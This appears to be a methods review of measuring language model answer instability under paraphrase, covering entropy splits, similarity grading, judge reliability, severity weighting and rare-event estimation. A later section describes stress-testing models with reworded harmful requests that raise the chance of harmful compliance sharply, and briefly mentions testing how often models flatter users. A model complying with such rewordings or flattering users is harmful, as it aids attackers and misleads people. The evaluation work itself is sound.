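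*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) avoids this by clustering the answers to all the prompts together, then counting how many answers to each prompt fall in each cluster. If every prompt has the same number of answers, this also keeps the between part from being negative.

The entailment check puts the question in front of each answer. When answers to several wordings are clustered together, the entailment model may put identical answers in separate clusters if it wrongly classifies two wordings as not equivalent. Using one fixed wording as the context for every answer prevents this.

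### How much uncertainty comes from paraphrasing

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both parts on the first 1,000 validation questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They tested GPT-3.5 and two seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2: the base model, trained only to continue text, and the chat model, trained further on human preferences.

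They used the variance of numerical representations of the answers instead of entropy, because it splits in the same way. For the two Llama models, they calculated the share of the total variance that lay between wordings, always with 12 answers per question.

| Division of the 12 answers | Expected share without a wording effect | Base, TriviaQA | Chat, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Chat, Natural Questions |
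|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wordings, 6 answers each | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 wordings, 4 answers each | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 wordings, 3 answers each | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 wordings, 2 answers each | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

Without the second column, a reader might conclude that wording causes more than half of the uncertainty. But an average of two answers varies a lot by chance, so the averages for different wordings would differ even if wording had no effect. Cox and colleagues give the expected share as 1 divided by the number of answers per wording. (With so few wordings, the exact value also depends on how one calculates the variances.)

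They conclude that the base model generalises well from one wording to another and that the chat model is more sensitive to wording. However, their formula complicates the comparison because it gives a share of exactly 50% when all 12 answers to a question are the same, even though the model has shown no sensitivity to wording. This happens because they add a small constant to the between-wording variance and twice that constant to the total, to avoid dividing zero by zero.

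If the published figures are averages of the shares for individual questions, this could explain much of the excess. Suppose a model unaffected by wording gave the same answer all 12 times on half of the questions. With two wordings, its average share would be about 33%, close to the 34.0% for the base model on TriviaQA. The chat model's shares could be higher because its answers were more often identical. Cox and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on human preferences can narrow the range of a model's answers.

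The constant cannot raise a share above 50%, so the results with six wordings are better evidence. Those shares exceed 50% by three to five percentage points, and the chat model's share is only about one point higher than the base model's.

### Spreading the samples over wordings

Cox and colleagues also tested whether sampling from several wordings makes errors easier to predict. They call this calibration, which usually means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They measured it with AUROC, which shows only whether wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty than right ones.

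For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the AUROC of the variance measure was 0.790 with six answers to one wording and 0.849 with one answer to each of six wordings. Six answers spread over different wordings were also slightly better than twelve answers to one wording, which gave 0.835. With six answers, using different wordings also raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, from 0.756 to 0.803. The gains on Natural Questions were smaller.

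With the reversed question, for example, the model looks fairly certain if we use only its answers to one wording, but its answers to both wordings together show one bit of uncertainty. Paraphrasing also did not reduce accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved AUROC but lowered accuracy.

With 12 answers to each TriviaQA question, the Llama chat model's AUROC rose from 0.792 with one wording to 0.836 with six, but the base model's rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. This difference doesn't depend on the constant in the formula for the shares, and it supports the view that the chat model is more sensitive to wording.

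### Opposite meanings of "epistemic"

Researchers often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the question and would remain however much the model learned. They disagree about which of the two parts of the split is epistemic and which is aleatoric.

Cox and colleagues call the between-wording part epistemic, because a model that understood a question would answer every wording the same way. They call the within-wording part aleatoric. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula but reverses the two labels.

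The labels differ because the prompts differ. Hou and colleagues start with an ambiguous question, such as "Who is the president of this country?", and add clarifications that name a country. These versions are not equivalent inputs, so their answers should differ, and the disagreement shows how ambiguous the original question was. Any uncertainty that remains after a clarification would then come from the model's lack of knowledge. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and that it departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty.

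Both choices make sense for their own prompts, but a method that mixes the two kinds of prompt can mislead. Azizi follows Hou and colleagues in calling the between part aleatoric. For factual questions, though, Azizi's "clarifications" only reword the question. On the reversed question, the method would attribute 0.53 bits to ambiguity. Azizi suggests clarifying the question when the between part dominates, but here the question is clear and the model is inconsistent.

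*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) adds a third label, "input ambiguity", for the semantic entropy of five greedy answers, one to each of five paraphrases of a question. One example asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993. It scores 0.72, but a question that gives the composer, country and date is hardly ambiguous. More likely, the model was uncertain about the fact and the paraphrases led to different answers.

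Their measure was still useful for predicting errors. For Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the semantic entropy of repeated answers to one prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the entropy of repeated answers was slightly better, at 0.73 against 0.71. Taparia and colleagues note that their scores do not add up to a total. For equivalent inputs, "variation between wordings" and "variation within wordings" are clearer terms, since neither part has a single cause. The undecided question's 0.97 bits could arise because the model doesn't know the answer or because the question has no definite one.

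### Grading how similar the answers are

Semantic entropy treats all differences in meaning between clusters as equally large. As Nikitin and colleagues point out, it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". Two models with the same cluster sizes get the same score, even if one model's answers are closely related and the other's are unrelated.

Kernel language entropy is an alternative that replaces semantic entropy's clusters with a matrix of similarities between answers. It scales the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, then calculates the entropy of its eigenvalues (numbers that show how the answers spread over independent directions of meaning). This is von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum systems.

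For two equally common answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. When s is 0, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as with two clusters. It falls to 0.47 bits when s is 0.8 and to zero when s is 1. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of similarities reproduces semantic entropy exactly.

They tested the method on 60 combinations of model and dataset and found that it generally predicted errors better than earlier measures. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84. Exceptions included Falcon 40B on Natural Questions, where the main version of the method scored 0.76 and semantic entropy scored 0.78.

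Walha and colleagues apply the split to von Neumann entropy, so that a tester can separate variation between prompts from variation within them without sorting answers into clusters. They take both the use of clarifications and the labels from Hou and colleagues. A tester can also grade differences and still get two parts that add up to the total by using variance, as Cox and colleagues did.

Grading similarity, rather than sorting answers into clusters, can hide the differences that matter most. Suppose one wording always produces "withhold the study drug" and another always produces "administer the study drug". If each answer has its own cluster, the between-wording part of the entropy is 1 bit. If the answers have a similarity of 0.96, as the embeddings in Frias's audit suggested, the between-wording part of the von Neumann entropy is only 0.14 bits. Nikitin and colleagues partly avoid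 this problem by basing similarity on entailment, which gives contradictory answers no direct similarity. Walha and colleagues use embeddings, so a tester who adopts their method should check how it scores contradictions.

### Comparison with people's judgments

All of these measures depend on software to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such measures with the judgments of 2,976 people. The researchers chose 100 prompts, half from CoQA and half from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled ten responses to each from one of three small open models. Each participant rated five pairs of responses from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent), for a total of 14,880 ratings. For each pair, the researchers averaged at least five ratings after removing the highest and the lowest.

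They tested four automatic measures of similarity, three based on matching words or tokens and one based on sentence embeddings. The measures' correlations with people's ratings of the pairs ranged from 0.71 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that a measure ranked the pairs exactly as people did. People also disagreed with one another, which limits how high a correlation can go, but at their level of agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) a perfect measure could still reach about 0.94.

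The overall figures also combine very different results. The embedding measure's correlation was 0.91 on CoQA and 0.70 on the real conversations for Llama's responses, but only 0.53 and 0.51 for Mistral's. Good results on short factual questions are therefore weak evidence of how well a measure will work on longer or more open requests.

Wu and colleagues then gave each response a consistency score, based on its similarity to the other nine responses to the same prompt. Here the embedding measure correlated at 0.80 with people's judgments, the highest of the existing measures, which included semantic entropy. A combination of 16 statistics based on token scores did about as well and can estimate consistency from a single response.

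The embedding measure made some large individual errors. When Mistral wrote recipes for a unique dessert, people's ratings gave a consistency of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the embedding measure gave 0.63. The recipes presumably used similar cooking vocabulary, but people saw different desserts. The embedding measure was too low on a CoQA question about what someone named Williams had become by winning, giving 0.42 where people's ratings gave 0.69.

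The participants compared responses to the identical prompt, so the study tests how well software recognises equivalent answers, not how well it detects the effect of rewording. Recognising equivalent answers may be harder across wordings, because rewording a prompt can change the style and length of a response without changing its content. A tester can check this by having people rate some pairs of responses from the same wording and some from different wordings. If the software wrongly separates equivalent answers more often across wordings than within them, the between-wording part will be too large.

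## Scoring how serious a changed answer is

Two answers can fall into different meaning clusters without the difference mattering to anyone. A severity score measures how much harm or loss an answer, or a change of answer, would cause. Most studies of rewording don't use one. Alkaeed and colleagues, for example, give a medical question a worst-case instability of 1 if any rewording changes whether the answer is right, and 0 otherwise. A rewording that makes a model confuse two mild rashes therefore counts as much as one that makes it miss a heart attack.

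### How quickly severe errors become rare

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, grades the severity of wrong answers from 21 open-weight models. It scores errors, not inconsistencies. Each model answered 10,000 queries on subjects such as law, history and finance, each asked once and in one wording. Other language models graded the answers from 0 to 4 in half-point steps.

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
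|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | A wrong middle name |
| 2 | Moderate error that a reader would rely on | The wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | Wrong central claim | The wrong law in answer to a legal question |
| 4 | Major fabrication | An invented court case |

Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

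N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a sets the overall number of errors, and b is the slope. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors with a severity of 1 or more. With a slope of 1, errors become ten times rarer with each added point of severity, so 100 errors reach severity 2, 10 reach severity 3 and 1 reaches severity 4. With a slope of 0.5, they become about three times rarer with each point, so 316 reach severity 2, 100 reach severity 3 and 32 reach severity 4.

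Wang compared all 210 pairs of models to find those with similar error rates but clearly different slopes. Wang found 31 such pairs when language models did the grading and 85 with what the paper calls human-consensus scores. The paper describes human ratings of only 519 responses from 15 models, so the basis for the higher count is unclear.

The paper's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. The table adds two other models from the same results, which cover about 4,000 queries.

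| Model | Wrong answers | Slope | Errors of severity 3 or more, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.66 | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.12 | 4,260 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.05 | 3,252 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 1.00 | 9,750 |

DeepSeek and Ministral make severe errors at the same rate, although their slopes suggest that DeepSeek's errors are far more often severe. This happens because Wang fits each slope only to errors above a cut-off that varies between models. The cut-off was 0.5 for DeepSeek, which includes every error, and 2.5 for Ministral. Applying Wang's formula to the published rates from 2.5 upwards gives slopes of 0.93 and 1.12. These slopes are based on about 44 and 73 errors, too few to tell the models apart.

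Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same slope, but Llama makes three times as many severe errors. So Wang is right in general that models with similar accuracy can differ in how bad their errors are, but the rates of severe errors show this better than the slopes do. When Wang compared the rates directly, 58 pairs of models with similar accuracy differed significantly at severity 3 or more.

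The slope also predicted errors poorly outside the data used to fit it. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models, and it was usually too low.

### Three scores for a pair of answers

To score how serious an inconsistency is, a tester could grade the severity of the answers to two equivalent wordings, then take either the difference between the grades or the worse grade. The tester could also score how much harm the change itself causes, whichever answer is right.

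Suppose a model can advise patients to stay at home, see a doctor within two days or go to an emergency department. The severities below are invented, and a changed answer scores one point for each level of care by which the two answers differ.

| Patient and right advice | Advice in each wording | Severities | Difference | Worse | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack: emergency | Doctor, home | 3, 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
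| Common cold: home | Home, emergency | 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mild skin infection: doctor | Home, emergency | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The asthma flip is more serious than the cold flip when each is scored by its worse answer. Scoring by the difference or the switch cost reverses that order, because neither wording gets the asthma patient to an emergency department, so changing the wording does little additional harm.

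Safety depends on the worse answer, but its score doesn't measure inconsistency. A model that told the asthma patient to stay at home in response to every wording would also score 4. The difference between the two scores can miss inconsistency. It is zero for the skin infection, although the model sends the patient to hospital in response to one wording and keeps them at home in response to the other.

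Only the switch cost detects that change, and it also works when nobody knows the right answer. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) shows why such a measure may be needed. Four systems answered questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. The paper argues that these changes rule out clinical use, because the same case must get the same diagnosis.

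Sampling inflates all three scores. Suppose a model sends the asthma patient to an emergency department 60% of the time and to a doctor within two days 40% of the time, whichever of the two wordings it gets. Wording has no effect, yet the severities of one answer sampled from each wording differ by 1.44 on average, the worse answer's severity averages 1.92 and the switch cost averages 0.48. Sampling two answers to the same prompt gives the same three averages, so subtracting these as a baseline brings all three scores to zero.

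After this subtraction, the worse-answer score is always half the difference score, because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Without the subtraction, the worse-answer score adds only the general level of harm, which a tester can report separately as the average severity.

### Missed care and unnecessary care

Some recent medical studies classify errors by their consequences. Gourabathina and colleagues compared models with physicians on edited triage cases, separating harm, such as missing necessary care, from overburden, which means recommending unnecessary care. Most models overburdened patients more than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. When deciding whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B had less overburden than several other models but much more harm under some edits.

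*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also counts errors in each direction. It rewrote triage cases as messages from patients without adding or removing facts. Two language models graded the advice, which counted as under-triage if it was less urgent than the accepted range and as over-triage if more urgent.

The paper also re-examines an earlier study's finding that a system under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. That figure is 33 out of 64 answers, based on 16 variants of each of four case descriptions. The descriptions covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Testing more variants would make the rate for these cases more precise but would reveal little about other emergencies.

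*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) grades severity in more detail. Its benchmark has 100 cases in which a doctor asks a specialist for advice. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, for appropriateness and potential harm. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the recommendations. Every model scored lower on the changed cases. But the score combines the benefits and harms of all the recommended actions, so a lower score does not show how many of the changes in the recommendations were severe.

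More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. When rewording a prompt causes an omission, the change may not look like a flip. If one wording produces sound advice and another produces the same advice without the instruction to return if breathing gets worse, the two texts will have nearly identical embeddings. A grader needs a list of what the answer should contain to notice the missing instruction.

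### Where weights come from

A tester who wants to combine changes into one score has to decide how many mild changes equal a severe one. These weights can come from experts, measured costs or convention. A bank could compare the interest it loses when a model wrongly rejects a borrower with the average loss when it wrongly approves one. Translation evaluation relies on convention, with reviewers classing errors as minor, major or critical and a fixed scheme setting the penalty for each class. A shared scheme makes evaluations comparable, but its penalties are not evidence of how much harm each class of error does.

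In NOHARM, physicians sorted possible harms into mild, moderate and severe, and Wu and colleagues gave these categories weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because nearby values gave much the same ranking of models. That stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The rule for combining ratings also affects how much weight an action gets. An action counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise, it was placed in a lower tier. If each physician independently recognised a truly severe harm 80% of the time, all three would do so 51% of the time. Nearly half of the severe harms would then get a third of their proper weight or less. The researchers adopted the rule because ratings of severe harm are noisy and have a large effect on the total.

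### When a change of weights reverses a ranking

Grades such as mild, moderate and severe form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the grades but not the distances between them. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 and taking the average assumes that the step from mild to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to severe.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total with weights 1, 2, 3 | Total with weights 1, 8, 24 |
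|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 10 | 1 | 83 | 164 |
| Model Q | 20 | 8 | 4 | 48 | 180 |

P looks worse than Q with the equally spaced weights but better with the NOHARM weights. If a mild change counts 1 and a moderate one 8, the order reverses when the weight of a severe change passes 18.7. Reporting this threshold lets readers decide whether they would weight a severe change above or below it.

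Some rankings don't depend on the weights. If one model has fewer changes than another at or above each grade, it does better under any weights that rise with severity. The ranking of P and Q does depend on the weights, because P has more changes overall but fewer severe ones.

The *ERRORQUAKE* results contain a similar case. Per thousand queries, Ministral-14B made 204 moderate errors (severity 1.5 to 2.5) and 4.3 severe ones (severity 3 or more), while Llama-3.1-8B made 184 and 9.8. With milder errors excluded, Ministral ranks worse if a severe error counts three times as much as a moderate one, as in NOHARM, but Llama ranks worse if a severe error counts five times as much. The severe rates are based on only 17 errors for Ministral and 39 for Llama, so chance could also change which model ranks worse.

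Wang also tested how the number of grades affects the ranking of the models' slopes. Merging the nine grades into seven produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.43 with the original, and merging them into five reduced the correlation to 0.16. Wang concludes that testers must use the full scale. But in a pilot study, human ratings reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels, so the ranking may depend on finer distinctions than the graders can make.

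A table that scores how serious each change of answer is can also supply the weights for weighted kappa. The choice of weights matters most when severe changes are rare, a case covered in the discussion of reworded harmful requests.

### How consistent the graders are

A grader that reacts to the style of a response will record changes in severity that didn't happen. Besides the translations described earlier, Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave their six judges reworded versions of the same 300 responses to requests for advice or decisions, and asked them to decide whether each version was safe. A model had edited each response in ten ways, such as making it more formal or moving the conclusion to the start, while keeping the facts and the overall assessment.

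| Judge | Same verdict on two versions | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.9% | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9% | 0.13 |

With Gemini as the grader, a perfectly invariant model could appear to switch between safe and unsafe about 22% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's alpha was low because its rare exceptions were seldom on the same responses.

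These figures probably overstate the effect of style. Two of the ten edits made the response's endorsement stronger or more cautious, which could reasonably affect whether it is safe. The judges also ran at their default temperatures, and the study has no same-prompt baseline. The verdicts were yes or no, so the results don't show how consistently the judges would grade severity.

Different judges agreed even less. The alpha between the six judges' safety verdicts on the English versions of the advice responses was −0.04, no better than chance, compared with 0.60 for responses to requests about violence and other overt harms. A severity score for financial advice may therefore depend more on the choice of judge than a score for violent content.

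Agreement between judges and clinicians can be much better. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician read patients' messages and a model's replies without seeing any other labels, and agreed with the judge models at a kappa of 0.81. But in one case where the patient needed urgent care, the judges read the reply as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, while the clinician thought it put off a decision the patient needed at once. Unweighted kappa counts this disagreement the same as one about a harmless case.

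Severity grades on a longer scale are harder to reproduce. In *ERRORQUAKE*, the reliability of a score (the share of its variance that reflects real differences between responses) was 0.37 for one judge model, 0.55 for the average of two judge models, and 0.85 for the average of three human raters.

The difference between two severities is less reliable than either severity, because it contains the errors of both while much of what the two answers have in common cancels out. If r is the reliability of each score and t is the correlation between the true severities under the two wordings, the reliability of the difference is

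r(1 − t) / (1 − r × t)

At a correlation of 0.7, it falls to 0.26 for the average of two judge models and 0.63 for the average of three people. A grader good enough to compare models' average severity may be too noisy to identify which answers changed in severity when the question was reworded.

A tester can estimate how much of the measured change comes from the grader by having it grade some responses twice, and also grade paraphrases of them, without showing it which prompt produced them. The tester can then subtract the changes the grader reports in these checks from the main result. People should also review the responses with the highest grades. In Wang's pilot study of 100 responses, the published rates imply that the judge models graded nine at 3 or above and that a human rater agreed on only two. The judges missed none that the human rated 3 or above, but there were only two such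 responses.

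## Rare severe inconsistencies, shown on reworded harmful requests

A severe change of answer can be too rare to appear in a test that samples ten answers per question. A model may refuse a harmful request almost every time but have a small chance of complying. An ordinary rewording can make compliance a thousand times more likely, even though the model still usually refuses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured both this chance and the effect of rewording in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

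### The same request 10,000 times

The test used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, without jailbreaks (tricks for getting around refusals). Five open models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with sampling. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
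|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The prompt never changed, so all the variation behind the last column comes from sampling. If one answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 10,000 answers, this is 63% if p is 1 in 10,000 and 10% if p is 1 in 100,000. The last column therefore roughly counts the requests for which p is above 1 in 10,000, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that most of its answers were harmful.

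The number of answers also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request.

With this many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly marked 1 refusal in 10,000 as harmful, a model that always refused would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The judge can't have made mistakes at that rate on every model, because Olmo-3-7B appeared to fail on only 17.9% of the requests, which corresponds to at most 2 mistakes per 100,000 answers. But models phrase their refusals differently, and the judge may misclassify some styles more often than others. To check this, people would have to read a sample of the answers marked harmful.

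### Importance sampling

Counting harmful answers directly took over three million answers per model. Importance sampling needs fewer. The tester samples from a different model, called the proposal model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then reweights each answer to correct for the difference:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

The sum runs over the k sampled answers x, where h(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the target model produces x, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal model produces x.

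Suppose the target model gives a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 times. A direct count of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of finding none, and its standard error is as large as the rate. If a proposal model gives the same answer 20% of the time, 1,000 samples will contain about 200 of them. Each is weighted by 0.001/0.20 = 0.005, so together they count as one harmful answer in 1,000, which is the correct rate. The standard error falls to about 6% of the rate.

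This works well only if the proposal model produces all of the target's harmful answers reasonably often. Suppose the target gives two different harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.0005, while the proposal gives one 20% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time. About 90% of samples of 1,000 answers will miss the second one, so the estimate will usually be near 0.0005, half the true total. When the second answer does appear, it has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 0.0055. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 0.001 over many runs, but almost every individual run is far off.

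Angell and colleagues used altered versions of each target model as proposals and searched for the version whose harmful answers best matched the target's. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples, and in some tests 500 were enough, so the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used ordinary but leading questions to test how often models flattered the user or invented facts. The reduction was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

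These comparisons cover only probabilities that a direct count can measure. The researchers left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, and even 10 harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of their estimates are as low as about 5 in a trillion, too small to check with any practical number of direct samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

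A later test of the importance sampling method gave worse results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 1,024 samples, to compare it with a method of their own. For three categories of harmful request, the importance sampling estimates, averaged over five runs, differed from direct counts by 31%, 44% and 129%. The competing method takes all its text from the target model. At intervals, it copies partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights to compensate.

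This was probably not a good test of importance sampling. In the first two categories, the target model's harmful answers were not rare (2.6% and 3.8% of the time), and the proposal model gave them even less often (2.3% and 1.9%), so using it could not reduce the number of samples needed. Directly counting harmful answers among 1,024 samples from the target would have given typical relative errors of about 19% and 16%.

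Liu and colleagues also tested a toxic story ending that a small model wrote about once in every 80,000 attempts. Importance sampling missed the event in 11% of runs, compared with the 84% expected from direct counts with the same budget. But its estimates varied slightly more from run to run than direct counts would have, because some were much too high.

Samples chosen to estimate the rate of one event can also give a poor estimate for a milder one. When Liu and colleagues reused the same samples for a broader definition of a toxic story, the error of importance sampling rose from 3% to 58%. A tester who needs rates at several levels of severity may need a separate proposal model for each.

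### Twenty-five rewrites of each request

To test the effect of wording, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewrites of each request. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests, leaving 309. The rewrites often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the worst rewrite raised this probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1 in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from 1 in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

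Smaller shifts can matter too, although they barely affect most measures of inconsistency. If a rewording raises the chance of a harmful answer from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the total variation distance is 0.001 and the excess flip rate is 0.000001. But over a million requests, the expected number of harmful answers rises from one to 1,000. For rare answers, a tester should therefore report the ratio of the two probabilities as well as the difference.

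Part of the apparent effect may be chance, as in any search for the worst wording. In the example with two harmful answers, about one estimate in ten was 5.5 times too high. If all 25 wordings had the same true probability, the chance of getting at least one such estimate would be 92%.

Angell and colleagues checked for this by drawing 100 new answers from the target model itself for the original and the worst rewrite of 100 requests. These are the shares of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

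| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The two columns would be about equal if wording had no effect. Noise therefore cannot explain the main result, though it probably still exaggerates some of the largest ratios. The check doesn't show how dangerous a typical rewrite is. The original requests are public, and developers may have trained their models to refuse them, in which case the models could do worse on almost any rewrite. Testing a randomly chosen rewrite of each request would help to find out.

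Some of the rewrites also change the meaning, although Angell and colleagues describe them as generally equivalent. In one published example, a customer wants help disputing a credit card charge. The customer openly states the aim of tricking the shop in the original request, but in the rewrite only asks for a refund, admits being at fault and expresses a wish to proceed legally. A more helpful answer to the rewrite may be justified.

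The judge adds to this problem because it is instructed to grade how well an answer helps with the request. It could mark a helpful answer to a milder rewrite as harmful. It also doesn't grade how much damage the help would do, so advice on posting fake reviews counts the same as advice on poisoning someone.

The five models are also small, with at most about 14 billion parameters. Commercial systems are often much larger and may screen requests and answers with separate filters, so their rates and shifts could be quite different.

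### Two models with the same expected loss

Suppose rewording changes 10% of model A's answers, and each change has a severity of 1. It changes only 0.1% of model B's answers, but each change has a severity of 100. For model C, rewording causes the same severe changes as for B and also changes half of the other answers, with a severity of 1 each.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
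| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of cases | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of cases | 1 | 10 | 10.9 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of cases | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Garcia-Lorite and Merino define expected loss as Σ p_i C_i, where p_i is the share of responses of type i and C_i is the loss from each one. This gives 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 for A and 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 for B.

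Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss across a specified worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%. B's worst 1% consists of the 0.1% of cases with a loss of 100 and another 0.9% with no loss, so its CVaR is 10. The comparison between A and B depends on the share chosen. Their CVaRs are equal for the worst 10% of cases, but B's is 100 times higher for the worst 0.1%.

A common formula for CVaR averages all losses at or above a percentile, which can fail badly with losses like these. B's 99th-percentile loss is zero, so the formula averages every case and gives 0.1. It gives 1 for A, which makes A look ten times worse than B. The tester can avoid this by sorting the cases by loss and averaging exactly the worst 1%.

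B's failures are also easy to miss. The number of cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This is about 3,000 cases for B. With 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance of finding no failures, in which case B's estimated expected loss and CVaR are both zero and B looks better than A. Measuring the failure rate takes many more cases than seeing one failure. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the expected loss takes 900 cases for A and about 100,000 for B. The cases must also cover different questions, not just different wordings.

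### Average, tail, worst case or limit

Expected loss is the natural choice when losses add up. Over 100,000 cases, A causes 10,000 losses of 1 and B causes 100 losses of 100. The totals are equal, so a company that pays for both from the same budget has no reason to prefer either model. Someone who still thinks B is worse may have set its severity too low. If each of B's failures is as bad as 1,000 mild ones, each should score 1,000, and expected loss will then favour A. On this view, CVaR counts severity twice, because the scores already include it.

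One reply is that testers rarely know severities that precisely. If the severity of B's failures could be anywhere from 20 to 1,000, its expected loss could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1. Another reply is that the distribution of harm can matter as well as the total. Good answers to other people don't make up for an answer that leads to someone's death, whereas a hundred slightly confusing answers only inconvenience a hundred people. A company may also have to close after one very large loss, even if its long-run average would have been good.

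CVaR gives more weight to the tail but almost none to the other cases. C changes about half of its answers and B almost none, yet their CVaRs for the worst 1% are 10.9 and 10. CVaR also relies on few observations. In a test with 1,000 cases, the worst 1% is ten cases, so each severe failure that happens to turn up adds about 10 to B's score.

The worst case over wordings is more relevant when someone is trying to get a harmful answer. If one wording out of 25 succeeds 28% of the time and the rest almost never do, a user who picks a wording at random succeeds about 1% of the time. An attacker who finds the bad wording and sends it ten times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. But the worst case doesn't account for how likely each wording is to be used, and it depends on the number and quality of the wordings tested. Averaging over the worst tenth of the wordings, which is CVaR applied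 to wordings instead of cases, gives a less fragile measure.

If testers set a hard limit on severe changes and average the rest, they don't have to decide how many mild changes equal one severe change. This suits decisions where no number of small improvements would justify an extra severe failure. Testers still have to decide where "severe" begins, and a change just below that line counts only towards the average.

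Proving that a model meets a strict limit also takes many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that severe changes occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester must run about 30,000 cases and find no severe changes. A model whose true rate is half the limit would pass this test only 22% of the time. Importance sampling could reduce the number of cases, but only for models whose weights are available.

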